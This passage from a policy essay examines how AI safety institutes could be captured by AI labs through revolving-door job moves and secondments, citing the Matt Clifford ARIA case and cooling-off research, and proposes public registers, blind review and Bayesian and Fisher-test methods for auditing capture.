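British civil servants may need permission for jobs they take within two years of leaving. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026), the rules are meant to prevent officials from being swayed by the hope of a reward, exploiting inside information, or giving an employer improper influence. The Commission advises on jobs for directors general, while departments decide on jobs for directors, deputy directors, and special advisers of equivalent rank. DSIT published its decisions only for the grades it decides on, so a tester below those grades at UK AISI could join a lab without appearing in them.

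The most recent list, from DSIT (2026), covers January to March 2026, when the department still ran UK AISI. It contains four moves, none to a lab and none identified as coming from UK AISI. Because the list leaves out most of the institute's staff, it is very weak evidence that nobody went to a lab. It was also slow to appear, since one person started a new job on 16 February and the department didn't publish the details until 25 June.

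The conditions would also work badly for testers. All four people had to stay out of "commercial discussions" that might involve their new employer until they left government. A safety test is not a commercial discussion, so under the same wording a tester who had accepted a job at Anthropic could keep testing Anthropic's models until her last day. The department's former head of AI incubation, who joined the Tony Blair Institute, may not lobby the government on the think tank's behalf for a year, but he may contact the government about the think tank's work "on matters aligned with government policy". Since ministers want more investment in AI, much of what a lab says to them would fit that description.

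The Commission's letters are much better because they give reasons that readers can dispute. The UKAI letter concerns a former chief digital officer who wanted to join the advisory board of a trade body for AI companies. The Commission thought the risk that the role was a reward was limited because he had not met the trade body or made decisions about it. It also thought his inside information was out of date because he had left more than 14 months earlier. However, the Commission relied largely on what the applicant, the trade body and the Cabinet Office told it, so a log of files handled would be a useful check.

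American rules depend more on what an official worked on and how much she earned. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* describes a lifetime ban on representing others in specific matters that a former official personally handled. Senior officials also face a cooling-off period, a time after leaving public office during which certain jobs or contacts are off limits. For a year, they may not contact their former agency on anyone's behalf. Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door* gives two years for the most senior. For most staff, "senior" depends on basic pay. An evaluator at the US institute who earned less than the threshold could call her old colleagues on a lab's behalf the day after she left, as long as she avoided the tests she had handled herself.

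Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that federal officials must also stay out of decisions affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. The same law generally keeps them out of decisions that would affect their own shares. Senior officials declare their investments publicly, while many below them do so only in confidence. British civil servants have to tell their department about shares whose value their work could affect, but the public doesn't normally see what testers declare.

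### The research chair who joined Anthropic

Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, and had advised two prime ministers on AI. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and at first remained ARIA's chair. The science minister gave most of the dates below in a letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). The starting date is less certain because it comes from a news report quoted on social media (Penfrat, 2026).

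| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic |
| August | They agree safeguards, including recusal from decisions that could benefit the company |
| 1 September | Clifford starts work, leading Anthropic's government affairs outside North America |
| 2 September | The public learns of the job |
| 4 September | A committee chair in Parliament, Chi Onwurah, questions the arrangement |
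| 6 September | Clifford decides to resign from ARIA |
| 18 September | McDonald describes tighter safeguards for a handover period |
| 6 November | The handover period ends |

Officials therefore knew 33 days before the public did. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, wrote that the safeguards had lasted five days, counting from the announcement. More accurately, the plan to keep Clifford as chair lasted for weeks in private and four days in public. The safeguards continued in a stricter form, since he stayed on for another two months.

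The case is decent evidence that publicity can change an arrangement officials had accepted, though Clifford might have resigned anyway. He wrote that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The case is not evidence of capture, because nobody has shown that ARIA made a decision in Anthropic's favour, and ARIA doesn't test Anthropic's models.

McDonald's letter omits the most important date, which is when Clifford's talks with Anthropic began. People usually discuss a job before they decide to take it. Without that date, an outsider can't tell whether the talks took a week, leaving hardly any gap, or began in May, in which case he could have chaired ARIA for more than two months with an undisclosed interest.

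In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether a conflict of interest could ever be too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald did not say how serious it would have to be. After Clifford resigned, Onwurah told Times Higher Education that questions remained (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

The September safeguards are still worth copying. They kept Clifford out of decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic by influencing the wider AI sector, which could include decisions about its rivals. They also ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic while he remained. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on whether anyone had used the safeguards, which is a rare requirement. But those reports went to officials, and the public needs at least a summary.

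### What cooling-off periods achieve

Cooling-off laws seem to delay moves into registered lobbying. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared American states that adopted such laws for legislators, at different times, with states that had not. The share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. The share who registered within two years fell by 5.4 points, from 9.4%.

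Some of that fall may not be real, because the data come from lobbying registers. Strickland's *The declining value of revolving door lobbyists* (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods had little or no effect on how many former legislators became lobbyists, and that the turnover and size of the legislature mattered more. According to a summary by the Public Affairs Council, Strickland also warns that people who have to wait may become "consultants" and never register. The studies may not conflict, since a law can delay registration without changing how many people eventually lobby.

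It is harder to show that the laws improve decisions. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, examined electricity prices in American states from 1960 to 1996. If regulators favour power companies because they want jobs there, restricting those jobs should make electricity cheaper. Prices for industrial customers were 5 to 9% lower in the first four years after a law, but the effect then disappeared, and households and other businesses saw no clear benefit. Even the temporary fall may be an overestimate, because industrial prices in those states were already an estimated 3 to 4% lower in the five years before the laws, though that difference was not statistically significant.

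Evidence from municipal bonds is more encouraging. *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* (Brancaccio and Kang, 2022) used differences between state rules for the officials who negotiate bonds with underwriters, the financial firms that sell them. According to Fisman and colleagues, bonds became simpler where states restricted these officials' later jobs, which suggests that underwriters had less influence over the design.

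A rule with a sharp threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll records of 22 million American federal employees to study the one-year post-employment ban on senior officials, which applies once basic pay reaches 86.5% of a particular level on the government's executive pay scale. In 35 agencies, unusually many officials earned just less than that. At the SEC, which was exempt until 2013, the pattern appeared only after the exemption ended. The paper estimates that 31% of staff in the affected agencies responded to the ban, giving up $11,000 in pay on average to avoid it.

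Those agencies also issued fewer rules, and the rules cost companies less to follow. This fits the theory that officials were favouring future employers, but the agencies differed from the rest of the government in other ways that might explain it. PoliSciData's *Sorting for K Street* summarises a related study of congressional staff, which found that those who kept their pay below the cutoff for a lobbying ban were more likely to become lobbyists than similar colleagues who did not. An institute should therefore base its rules on job moves on which labs' models a person has tested, since she can't easily adjust that to avoid a ban.

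### A register of job moves

The register should connect each person's move to the decisions she made. This invented entry is for a tester who leaves for a lab:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Lead evaluator, biology tests |
| Earlier lab jobs | Engineer at Lab B, 2022 to 2024 |
| Shares and options | Lab B, £100,000 to £250,000, sold in March 2025; none in Lab A |
| Job talks | Began with Lab A on 4 May; accepted an offer on 12 June |
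| Recusals | From 4 May, all tests of Lab A's models and of competing models |
| Whether used | Nine relevant decisions arose; a colleague made all nine |
| Files handled in the previous two years | Three tests and two reports on Lab A's models; four of its change requests |
| Destination | Lab A, safeguards team, from 1 September |
| Conditions | One year without contacting the institute for Lab A; no work on tests she designed |

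A tester at an institute should report job talks with a lab within two working days of their start. Talks should count as having started when either side raises a job and the other doesn't turn it down. If the duty to report began only with a formal offer, a tester could spend months discussing a job with a lab while grading its safeguards.

The list of a tester's files should go back further than her job talks with a lab. The patent examiners favoured firms that they might only have hoped to join, so a tester's leniency could start well before a recruiter calls. With the list, an auditor could find every softened conclusion she approved and check whether she had treated other labs the same way. A softened conclusion that she approved a fortnight after the talks began would deserve more attention, though the date alone would not show that she was wrong.

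For each recusal, the institute should count the decisions it covered and record who made each one, because a written recusal doesn't prove that the person stayed out of them. If the count is zero for a tester who spent half her time on Lab A's models, either work on those models stopped or nobody kept the record. Recusal should also cover competitors' models, because someone about to join Anthropic could help it by judging OpenAI's models too harshly.

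Every tester needs an entry for shares, including those with no plans to leave. The entry should cover options and shares that the tester will receive later, as well as her immediate family's holdings. Giving values in bands is enough for readers to judge the conflict without learning the exact amounts. The simplest rule, which Kalkar and colleagues endorse, is that nobody tests models from a company in which they hold shares. Some testers may be unable to sell their shares in a private company, but they could still test models from companies that don't compete with it.

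The destination field has to cover jobs after the first one, because people like Curtis Wright, who reviewed OxyContin, do not always go straight to the company concerned. The institute should ask leavers for updates for at least two years, make this a term of their contracts, and mark missing answers as unknown. Missing answers can leave a wide range of possible results, as in Jared Heern's study of 818 American utility regulators, described in the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023). Heern found later jobs for 473 of them, half of whom had gone to the industries they regulated or to related work such as consulting. Depending on where the other 345 went, the share of all 818 who made such moves could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

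Some of this information is private, and publishing it too early could harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as a tester who talks to a lab and decides to stay. The institute should report job talks to its auditor at once and publish them only if the person takes the job. For junior staff, it could publish roles without names. Leaders influence every report, so their talks should become public as soon as they accept an offer, even if the lab would prefer to wait for its own announcement. If Clifford had already accepted by 31 July, the public would have learned of the move about a month earlier under that rule.

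### How strict a ban should be

Barring testers from joining labs for a year or two would be the simplest way to stop them from favouring future employers. But it would also remove an incentive to test well, since some testers work hard partly to impress labs. And it would make the institute a less attractive place to work, which is one reason Tabakovic and Wollmann give for why their results don't by themselves justify a ban.

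Suppose a tester thinks she has an even chance of moving after two years to a lab that would pay her £300,000 a year. A ban that left her without pay for a year would have an expected cost to her of £150,000, equivalent to a pay cut of £75,000 for each of her two years at the institute. If the institute paid her £100,000 during the ban, the equivalent cut would still be £50,000 a year. Many good candidates would decline a job on those terms.

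The evidence on how revolving-door laws affect recruitment is mixed. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that regulators in states with these laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. Fisman and colleagues found that the laws reduced the average number of new candidates per state legislative race from 0.92 to about 0.78. But they also cite a study in which restrictions raised the average education of Italian local politicians.

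Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate from a model that abolishing the American one-year ban would increase recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency towards companies by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, puts the increase in leniency at almost 3%. On these figures, the ban barely reduces recruitment and makes officials slightly less lenient. But the figures cover the whole federal workforce, and an AI expert with an offer from a lab has more to lose than the average official. They are also for a ban on contacting a former agency, which is much less of a burden than a ban on taking the job.

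A contact ban therefore seems the better choice for most testers. For a year after leaving the institute, a tester should not contact it on behalf of any lab whose models she has tested, whatever her grade or pay. She should never work on a lab's response to a test she designed, because that would exploit her inside knowledge even if she spoke to nobody at the institute. She could still join the lab the day after she leaves and do other safety work there, which may benefit the public.

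Recusal works when a person can hand over a small part of the job, which is harder for the head of an institute. If a third of the models come from the head's future employer and most of the rest compete with it, the head would have almost none left to work on. The head should then step down as soon as talks become serious and wait, on full pay, for perhaps six months before joining the lab. Paying one person for half a year would cost far less than rechecking every report that person had approved.

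## Recording secondments into government

Rules on job moves are mostly written for people who leave one employer before starting with another. On a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while remaining an employee of another, and expects to return. A lab engineer on secondment to an institute could judge a rival's safeguards while still drawing a salary from the lab, holding its shares and answering to a manager there.

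Lobbying registers cover approaches by outsiders, so they miss secondees, who talk to officials as colleagues. Cooling-off periods deal mainly with officials who take new jobs, not secondees who return to their old ones. Secondments may not be publicly advertised either, because they are an exception to the civil service's rules on fair and open recruitment (Scottish Government, 2025).

A log of labs' change requests would have the same gap, because it leaves out what testers say among themselves. If a secondee at a team meeting suggested deleting the word "serious" from a report, that would count as internal discussion and go unrecorded, although the same suggestion would have needed a record a month earlier, before the secondment began.

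### Outside staff in the technology department

*Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an investigation for the news site openDemocracy, found that three outside organisations had placed staff in DSIT, which at the time ran both AI policy and UK AISI. The three were Tony Blair's think tank, the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, and Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice. None of the findings concerns UK AISI's tests.

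Laura Gilbert led data science and AI teams in Downing Street until January 2025. According to the article, the Blair institute then hired her and seconded her straight back to her old job, a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Gilbert told openDemocracy that the secondment came from the Ellison Institute and that she was helping an interim replacement take over as her team moved into DSIT. She left after four months and became the Blair institute's head of AI. OpenUK's speaker profile, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, describes a job at the Ellison Institute with one day a week on secondment to the Blair institute and another at DSIT.

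A handover is a good reason to bring someone back, and nobody has shown that Gilbert changed a decision to suit either organisation. But the accounts disagree about who employed her and whether she was doing her old job, both of which a public record would have made clear from her first day.

The Blair institute also paid for its senior policy adviser, Tom Westgarth, to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. Shone reports that Westgarth claimed a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, but in the LinkedIn text that openDemocracy quotes, he says only that he advised "on delivering" the plan. Drafting a policy gives much more influence than helping to carry it out. The Blair institute replied that he had announced the secondment at the time, which made its existence public but doesn't show what he worked on.

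Faculty sent DSIT a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024. The company has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both were with other departments, so the timing is very weak evidence that the secondment helped. The government declined to say what the employee had done, but said its usual ethics rules apply to all secondees.

The public learned more about an earlier Faculty secondment, to Peter Kyle's office before he became technology secretary. Kyle was then in opposition, so the help counted as a political donation. Labour reported that the person worked there one day a week for two months and valued this at £36,000, or roughly £4,000 a day. No similar declaration was necessary once Kyle was in government, where an adviser could influence actual policy.

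### What outsiders get when they ask

In 2025 several public bodies received the same freedom of information request about secondments from technology and AI companies since 5 July 2024. The National Archives' *Secondments from AI & Tech Companies* records a request for the number of secondees and, for each one, the employer, the start and end dates, who paid, and a summary of the work. Neither The National Archives nor the Serious Fraud Office had any such secondees. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, received a request for the number alone. Its *IC-384708-Z6P6* (2025) gives the outcome as "information not held", which could mean that the ICO had no secondees or that it kept no list of them.

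A wider version of the request covered secondees from any employer. That is the better question, because a department might not count a think tank such as Blair's as a technology company. The answers to it varied widely:

| Body | Number | Employer | Dates | Who paid | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | 3 | Named | Given | Given, but not for each person | Team given, but not for each person |
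| The National Archives | 2 | Type of government body only | Given | Given | Withheld |
| SFO | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

ONS's *FOI reference* covers three secondees, including one from the Ellison Institute due to stay from May 2025 to May 2027. One of the three worked on a programme for integrating data, but readers can't tell whether it was the Ellison secondee, or who paid them. A useful answer has to put all the fields for each secondee in the same row.

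The other two bodies cited privacy. The National Archives' *Staff Secondments* explains that someone could identify a secondee by matching their employer and work to a LinkedIn profile. The SFO withheld everything, including the number of secondments, because staff would reasonably expect it not to release such details.

Central government already collects most of this information. According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, every ministerial department now reports its secondments, the outside organisations involved and the secondees' grades. The Cabinet Office refused to publish a breakdown in November 2025, saying there were so few records that people could be identified. In January 2026 it refused to release even a list of the organisations.

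That refusal looks excessive, because two departments released such lists within months. HM Treasury (2026) named 17 organisations that had sent it staff, including Lloyds, Aviva and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2026) named more than 40, including RWE, SSE and an entry for "Fuels Industry UK/Exxon Mobil". An older table from BEIS, a former business department, gave more detail, showing secondees' employers, dates and, in many cases, work, with only the names blacked out.

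No secondment between a lab and an AI safety institute, in either direction, appears in these answers or in openDemocracy's investigation. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because the answers come from other bodies and none concerns CAISSI. In March 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that it had no secondees from Palantir, and two weeks later gave the same answer about the consulting firm Hakluyt. Each answer covered only the firm it was about, so both could be accurate while Westgarth was working in the building. An MP could get a more useful answer by asking whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any other lab has ever seconded anyone to UK AISI.

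### Fellowships with company backing

A company can also pay for someone else's employees to work in government. In January 2026 ministers announced that a group of AI fellows would spend a year building tools for transport, policing, healthcare and national security. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, ran the programme with $1 million from Meta, about £726,000 according to *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026). The five fellows named in the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* came from universities and the Turing Institute, not from Meta.

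None of the five fellows has a job at Meta to return to, which is a real safeguard. The tools are also open source, so outsiders can inspect them. But the announcement doesn't say who chose the projects or which officials supervise the fellows, and those people decide whether the donor gets any influence. It names the fellows, so ministers evidently don't think privacy rules out naming outside experts in government.

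Other British schemes bring in company employees directly. *DSIT tech secondees*, a page from the technology trade body techUK, advertised 25 part-time secondments of 12 months each, partly to help make Britain "an AI powerhouse". A part-time secondee may hear about a policy in government and be back at the company the next day. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) describes another scheme, for digital and data specialists, in which secondees stay for six to 12 months and must declare outside interests.

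The US Tech Force is much larger. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists to federal agencies for two years, and its initial partners included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to MeriTalk. Most of its early-career recruits are ordinary hires, but partner companies are expected to supply more than 100 managers, some of whom will be on leave from their jobs. Federal agencies direct their work, and the law generally bars their companies from paying them for it.

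They can still keep a large financial interest in those companies. An employee who resigns normally loses any unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over. In March 2026 the Justice Department advised that Tech Force managers could keep such shares while in government, as long as the shares were not payment for government work. Kupor (2026), who runs the agency behind the programme, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone the programme wants has such shares and would not come if they had to give them up.

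The shares were payment for past work, so the legal reasoning is plausible, but the conflict of interest remains. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, who said he would have refused to let someone with AI shares advise on AI. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that the managers would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". At CAISI, this restriction would bar a manager from OpenAI from nearly all work, including tests of rivals' models.

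### The accountants who advised on tax law

In an older case, the British Parliament examined what secondees working on tax policy did after they returned to their firms. The four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, lent staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law. One KPMG employee advised on measures including the patent box, which taxes income from patents at a lower rate. Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support* reports that Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said at a hearing in January 2013 that he then joined a KPMG team that did patent box work for clients. The committee's report in April added that KPMG had produced brochures presenting the new rules as an opportunity to pay less tax, according to the New Statesman (2013).

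Hodge said the employee had "helped write the law". KPMG's head of tax replied that secondees gave technical advice and did not write legislation, and that helping companies claim the tax break was exactly what Parliament wanted. In Tax Journal's *PAC’s analysis ‘bears almost no resemblance to reality’*, a senior tax official adds that secondees were few and closely directed by senior officials. A list of the drafts the employee worked on, with his comments, would have done much to settle the dispute. Without one, the case is good evidence that a firm can profit from a secondee's knowledge, but it doesn't show that he shaped the law to favour KPMG's clients.

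In the UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013), Hodge called the arrangement "a ridiculous conflict of interest" that a code of conduct should ban. The government rejected the committee's proposal for rules on such conflicts in a code, saying that secondees already signed an agreement with the Treasury and their employer to protect confidential information and report any conflict. But once a tax law is public, an adviser can sell their knowledge of how it works without leaking anything.

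Taxation's *Treasury figures cast doubt on PAC claims* (2015) reports that the four firms sent the Treasury eight people between 2012 and 2014, and argues that so few people could hardly have had undue influence. That number is somewhat reassuring about tax policy as a whole, but the patent box complaint concerned just one person. The secondments continued, and PwC was still on the Treasury's list in 2026.

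### What the record should contain

An institute should publish an entry for every secondee. This one is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Employer | Lab A |
| Who pays | The institute refunds Lab A the full salary; Lab A shares worth £50,000 to £100,000 vest during the posting |
| Dates and hours | 1 March to 31 August 2027, full time |
| Line manager | The institute's head of cyber testing, a permanent official |
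| Files and drafts | Software that runs the hacking tests; no test plans or reports |
| Information seen | That software's code; no unpublished test questions or rival models |
| Right of return | Yes, to Lab A's infrastructure team |
| Since the posting | Two calls to the institute, both about software faults; Lab A won a Cabinet Office contract in November 2027 |

The employer field should list every organisation that employs the person or has lent them to another, which would have clarified Gilbert's case. Naming the line manager lets an auditor check the usual defence that officials closely direct their secondees. The last field should cover contracts across the whole government, because Faculty's contracts came from departments that had not hosted its employee. A contract proves little by itself, but an auditor can ask whether the secondee had any part in it.

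The institute's document system should also label a secondee's edits with the employer's name. If a secondee from Lab A suggests changing a test plan or finding, the institute should log it as a change request from Lab A, even if the lab knew nothing about it. This may be unfair to an engineer who is only trying to help, but nobody else can tell whether the engineer is acting for the lab.

The institute should publish each secondee's employer, payer, dates, manager and planned work on the day the person starts. When the secondment ends, it can add the files and information the person saw, under broad headings where the details are sensitive, and update the last field for two years. It can leave out junior secondees' names. To address the privacy objection, the secondment agreement should state what the institute will publish, so that secondees have no reason to expect secrecy. The institute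 should publish the same record for testers it lends to a lab.

### Keeping the skills

Secondments can give an institute skills it could not otherwise afford or find. They typically last three months to two years, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, so an institute can get a specialist for one project without creating a permanent job. Someone who has run thousands of AI agents at once could fix an unreliable test system in weeks. Cynthia Brown, a lawyer at the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, told Nextgov/FCW that people the government wants from companies should leave those companies first. That would reduce conflicts of interest, but few engineers would resign for a six-month project.

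The institute can keep most of this benefit by letting lab secondees build tools but not choose tests, judge models or edit reports. Secondees should work full time under a permanent official and see only what the task requires. For a year after returning to their lab, they should not work on its response to the institute's tests. Before taking secondees from a lab, the institute should look for the same skills at universities, other governments and non-profit evaluators, whose staff have less to gain from a favourable report.

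The institute should also pay secondees' salaries, so that it doesn't come to depend on labs for free staff. If a secondee earns £300,000 a year, six months would cost £150,000, and ten such postings would cost £1.5 million, or about 2% of UK AISI's annual budget.

Some tests require detailed knowledge of one lab's safeguards, but a secondee from that lab would have a severe conflict of interest. The institute can instead call the lab's engineers, ask how the safeguards work, and record anything they ask for in return.

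## Judging what the records show together

Suppose a lab asks an institute to soften a report, pays for research the institute wants and later hires the report's author. Each event may have an innocent explanation, so an auditor who reviews them separately might clear all three, even if together they suggest capture. A journalist who considers them together might mistake a coincidence for capture. Reviewers should decide how to combine the records before reading them, to avoid both mistakes.

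### A procedure for reaching a finding

A claim of capture depends on an idea of the public interest and on a difficult counterfactual, as Engstrom (2013) points out. At an institute, the counterfactual is what the testers would have decided if the lab had kept quiet. An auditor can make both explicit in five steps:

1. Before a test begins, state what the institute should do in the public interest.
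2. List every decision the institute then makes about the model, including those the lab disliked.
3. Attach to each decision the lab's requests, the access it gave, its money, and any job moves or secondments, within a period fixed in advance.
4. Compare the decision with the stated standard, with earlier drafts and with the institute's treatment of other labs.
5. Look for other explanations of any difference, and ask what evidence would rule each one out.

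The standard has to be written before the report is read, because someone who writes it afterward can choose one that the report fails. It also has to be specific enough for critics to dispute, as Carpenter and Moss urge in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. "Publish how long the testers took to break the safeguards" is specific enough because a critic could reply that the figure helps attackers, whereas "Protect the public" is too vague. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest can be derived from the laws Congress has passed. Britain has no such law for the most advanced AI, so the standard would have to come from UK AISI's mission and a written test plan.

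This invented table applies the procedure to three decisions about Lab A's model:

| Decision | Standard set in advance | What the institute did | Lab A's request | Jobs and money | Labs B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tests | 20 days | 20 days | Shorten to 10 | None | 20 days each |
| Summary of safeguards | Give the time needed to break them | Left the time out | Leave it out, because customers might misread it | Lead author joined Lab A five months later | Time given for both |
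| Publication date | Day of release | Three weeks late | None recorded | None | B on time, C three weeks late |

The summary of safeguards deserves an investigation, because the institute departed from its standard, did what the lab asked and treated the other labs differently. The late report is much weaker evidence, since Lab C's was just as late. The hacking tests belong in the table even though nothing went wrong with them, because a list of only suspicious decisions would make any institute look captured.

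The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tried part of this at a bank regulator. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), it examined how well the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) protects itself against capture by the large banks it supervises. GAO read the files of three bank examinations. In two of them, examiners had proposed formal criticisms that never reached the final letter to the bank. One file mentioned that the bank had started to address the problem and that another regulator planned to review it. That may have been a good reason to drop the criticism, but the files did not explain how the OCC made that decision. The OCC's rules also required staff to delete drafts. File names showed that one final letter was the ninth version, and the earlier eight were gone.

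Even auditors with access to the files could therefore see only what the examiners had proposed and what the bank received. According to GAO, by October 2022 the OCC had changed its template so that examiners must record why a proposed criticism was left out of the letter. An institute should adopt that rule from the start. It should also list the weaknesses that testers mention to a lab privately but leave out of the report, because mentioning a weakness only in private is an easy way to soften a report without editing it. The OCC's nearest equivalent is informal recommendations that banks don't have to follow, and it still rejects GAO's advice to track them.

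### How far a record should change one's mind

Evidence supports a suspicion of capture only if it is more likely where capture has happened than where it has not. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if capture has happened ÷ probability of the evidence if it has not

To update the starting probability of capture, one converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. The numbers in the following example are invented.

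An auditor starts with a 10% chance that a lab has captured an institute, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that the two held 40 meetings last year. Because testing requires constant contact, she puts the probability of that many meetings at 0.9 if the institute is captured and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 9 and the chance of capture rises only to about 11%. Frequent contact would also be weak evidence of capture at the OCC, where 67 of the 69 staff whom GAO interviewed said they regularly communicated and met with bank officials during examinations.

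Now suppose she had started at 10% and found a pattern of softened findings for which the institute had recorded no reason. She gives such a pattern a probability of 0.5 under capture, because a lab might influence the institute less visibly, and 0.05 without capture. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 9 and the chance of capture rises to about 53%. If she had searched complete records and found no such pattern, the chance would have fallen to between 5 and 6%.

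A 53% chance is enough to justify an investigation but not a finding of capture. Carpenter and Moss compare weak claims of capture to suspecting a son of murder because he argued with his father a few days before his father's death. The police should question the son, but a court should require more evidence before convicting him.

Nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI safety institute, so the auditor should try different ones. If healthy institutes produced such a pattern one time in five instead of one in twenty, the chance of capture would rise from 10% to only about 22%. If she kept her original probabilities but started from a 1% chance, she would end at about 9%. She should publish her starting chance and both probabilities so that critics can substitute their own. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes her ask how often a healthy institute would produce the same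 records.

Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of evidence can give a badly wrong answer if they share a cause. Suppose the auditor finds unexplained softening in two reports. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 9 by 10 for each report gives 100 to 9, or a 92% chance of capture. But if the same nervous lawyer edits every report, then once one has been softened, a second probably will be too, whatever the lab does. If, given the first, the second has a probability of 0.9 under capture and 0.8 without it, it adds a ratio of only 1.125, and the chance of capture is about 56%. A newspaper story about the two reports would add nothing if the reporter had worked from the same files.

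### When ten requests are too few

An institute that accepts a larger share of change requests from labs than from their critics may be favouring the labs, but when there are few requests, even a large gap could be due to chance. Suppose an institute accepts 9 of 10 requests from a lab and 5 of 10 from outside critics. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least that large if acceptance had nothing to do with who asked. There are 38,760 ways to pick which 14 of the 20 requests succeed, and 5,460 of them give a gap at least that large in one direction or the other. The probability, called the p-value, is 5,460 ÷ 38,760, or about 0.14 (roughly one in seven).

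If the critics had got only 1 of 10 requests accepted, the p-value would be about 0.001, and luck would be a poor explanation. That doesn't mean the chance of innocence is one in a thousand, because the test assumes no favouritism and doesn't account for how common favouritism is. A p-value of 0.14 doesn't clear the institute either. With 20 requests on each side and the same acceptance rates, it would drop to about 0.014.

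An auditor may need several years to collect enough requests, especially from critics, because they rarely see a draft. The test also treats each request as a separate decision, but if one tester answered all ten of the lab's requests in an afternoon, those answers are closer to one decision than to ten.

The OCC's checks on departing staff have the same problem. When examiners leave for a bank they recently examined, someone who covers another bank reviews their work for unsupported decisions or undue favours. The OCC carried out 16 of these reviews between 2015 and 2017, and one noted possible ethics violations. That is about 6%, but with so few reviews the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to about 30%. GAO also found three people who had worked on matters involving their new employer in the year before they left, and nobody had reviewed their work.

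### Judging requests without knowing who made them

Even a tiny p-value shows only that the institute treated two groups differently, and it may have had good reason to. A lab knows its own model and often sees the draft, so many of its requests may correct real errors. Outside critics may ask for tests the institute can't run. Some will also ask for more than they expect to get in order to make a point, while a lab with experienced lawyers may ask only for what it expects to get.

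Blind review can separate merit from favouritism. Someone in the auditor's office rewrites every request in the same plain style, removes the names, attaches the relevant test data and hides the institute's answer. Two technical reviewers then decide separately whether a good institute would have agreed. Suppose the institute granted nine requests from the lab and five from its critics. If the reviewers accept the same requests, the gap reflects the quality of the requests. If they accept only four of the lab's nine, the auditor should read the other five closely, along with any job moves and money connected to them.

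The disguise will sometimes fail because a request includes a detail only a lab could know, such as the day it replaced a filter. The reviewers should therefore guess the source of each request after judging it. With ten requests from each side, they would get about ten right by luck, so 18 correct guesses out of 20 would mean the review was not blind. Reviewers who used to work at labs might also favour a lab's way of arguing without knowing whose argument it was, so at least one reviewer should never have worked at a lab.

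### Other explanations for a softened report

An industry can benefit from a decision it did nothing to corrupt. Carpenter and Moss mention, as other explanations, drift inside an agency, coincidence, mistakes, and rules that serve the public and happen to help companies. At an institute, the most likely alternatives to capture are correct technical advice, political control, a lack of staff, and honest agreement.

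Ruling out some of the other explanations can greatly change the odds. In the invented example, the probability of unexplained softened findings without capture was 0.05. Suppose 0.02 of that comes from correct advice that nobody wrote down, 0.02 from a staff shortage, and 0.01 from everything else. If the auditor can rule out the advice and the shortage, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 50, and the chance of capture rises from 53% to about 85%.

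Correct technical advice is the easiest to check, because the test data should still support it. The auditor can have someone rerun the disputed test, or ask whether the same argument would have changed a report on another lab's model. If the lab persuaded the institute that four apparently dangerous answers would not work, an outside biologist can check them. Capture is more likely if the data don't support the change, or if the institute rejected the same argument from a smaller company.

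Political control means that ministers or the White House softened or stopped a report for their own reasons. The White House's hold over CAISSI makes this a serious possibility. The halt to the centre's publications covered models in general, including those of DeepSeek, the American labs' Chinese competitor. Those labs would presumably have wanted the reports on DeepSeek to continue, so a complete halt fits political control somewhat better than capture. But a lab might have accepted losing those reports in order to stop reports on its own models.

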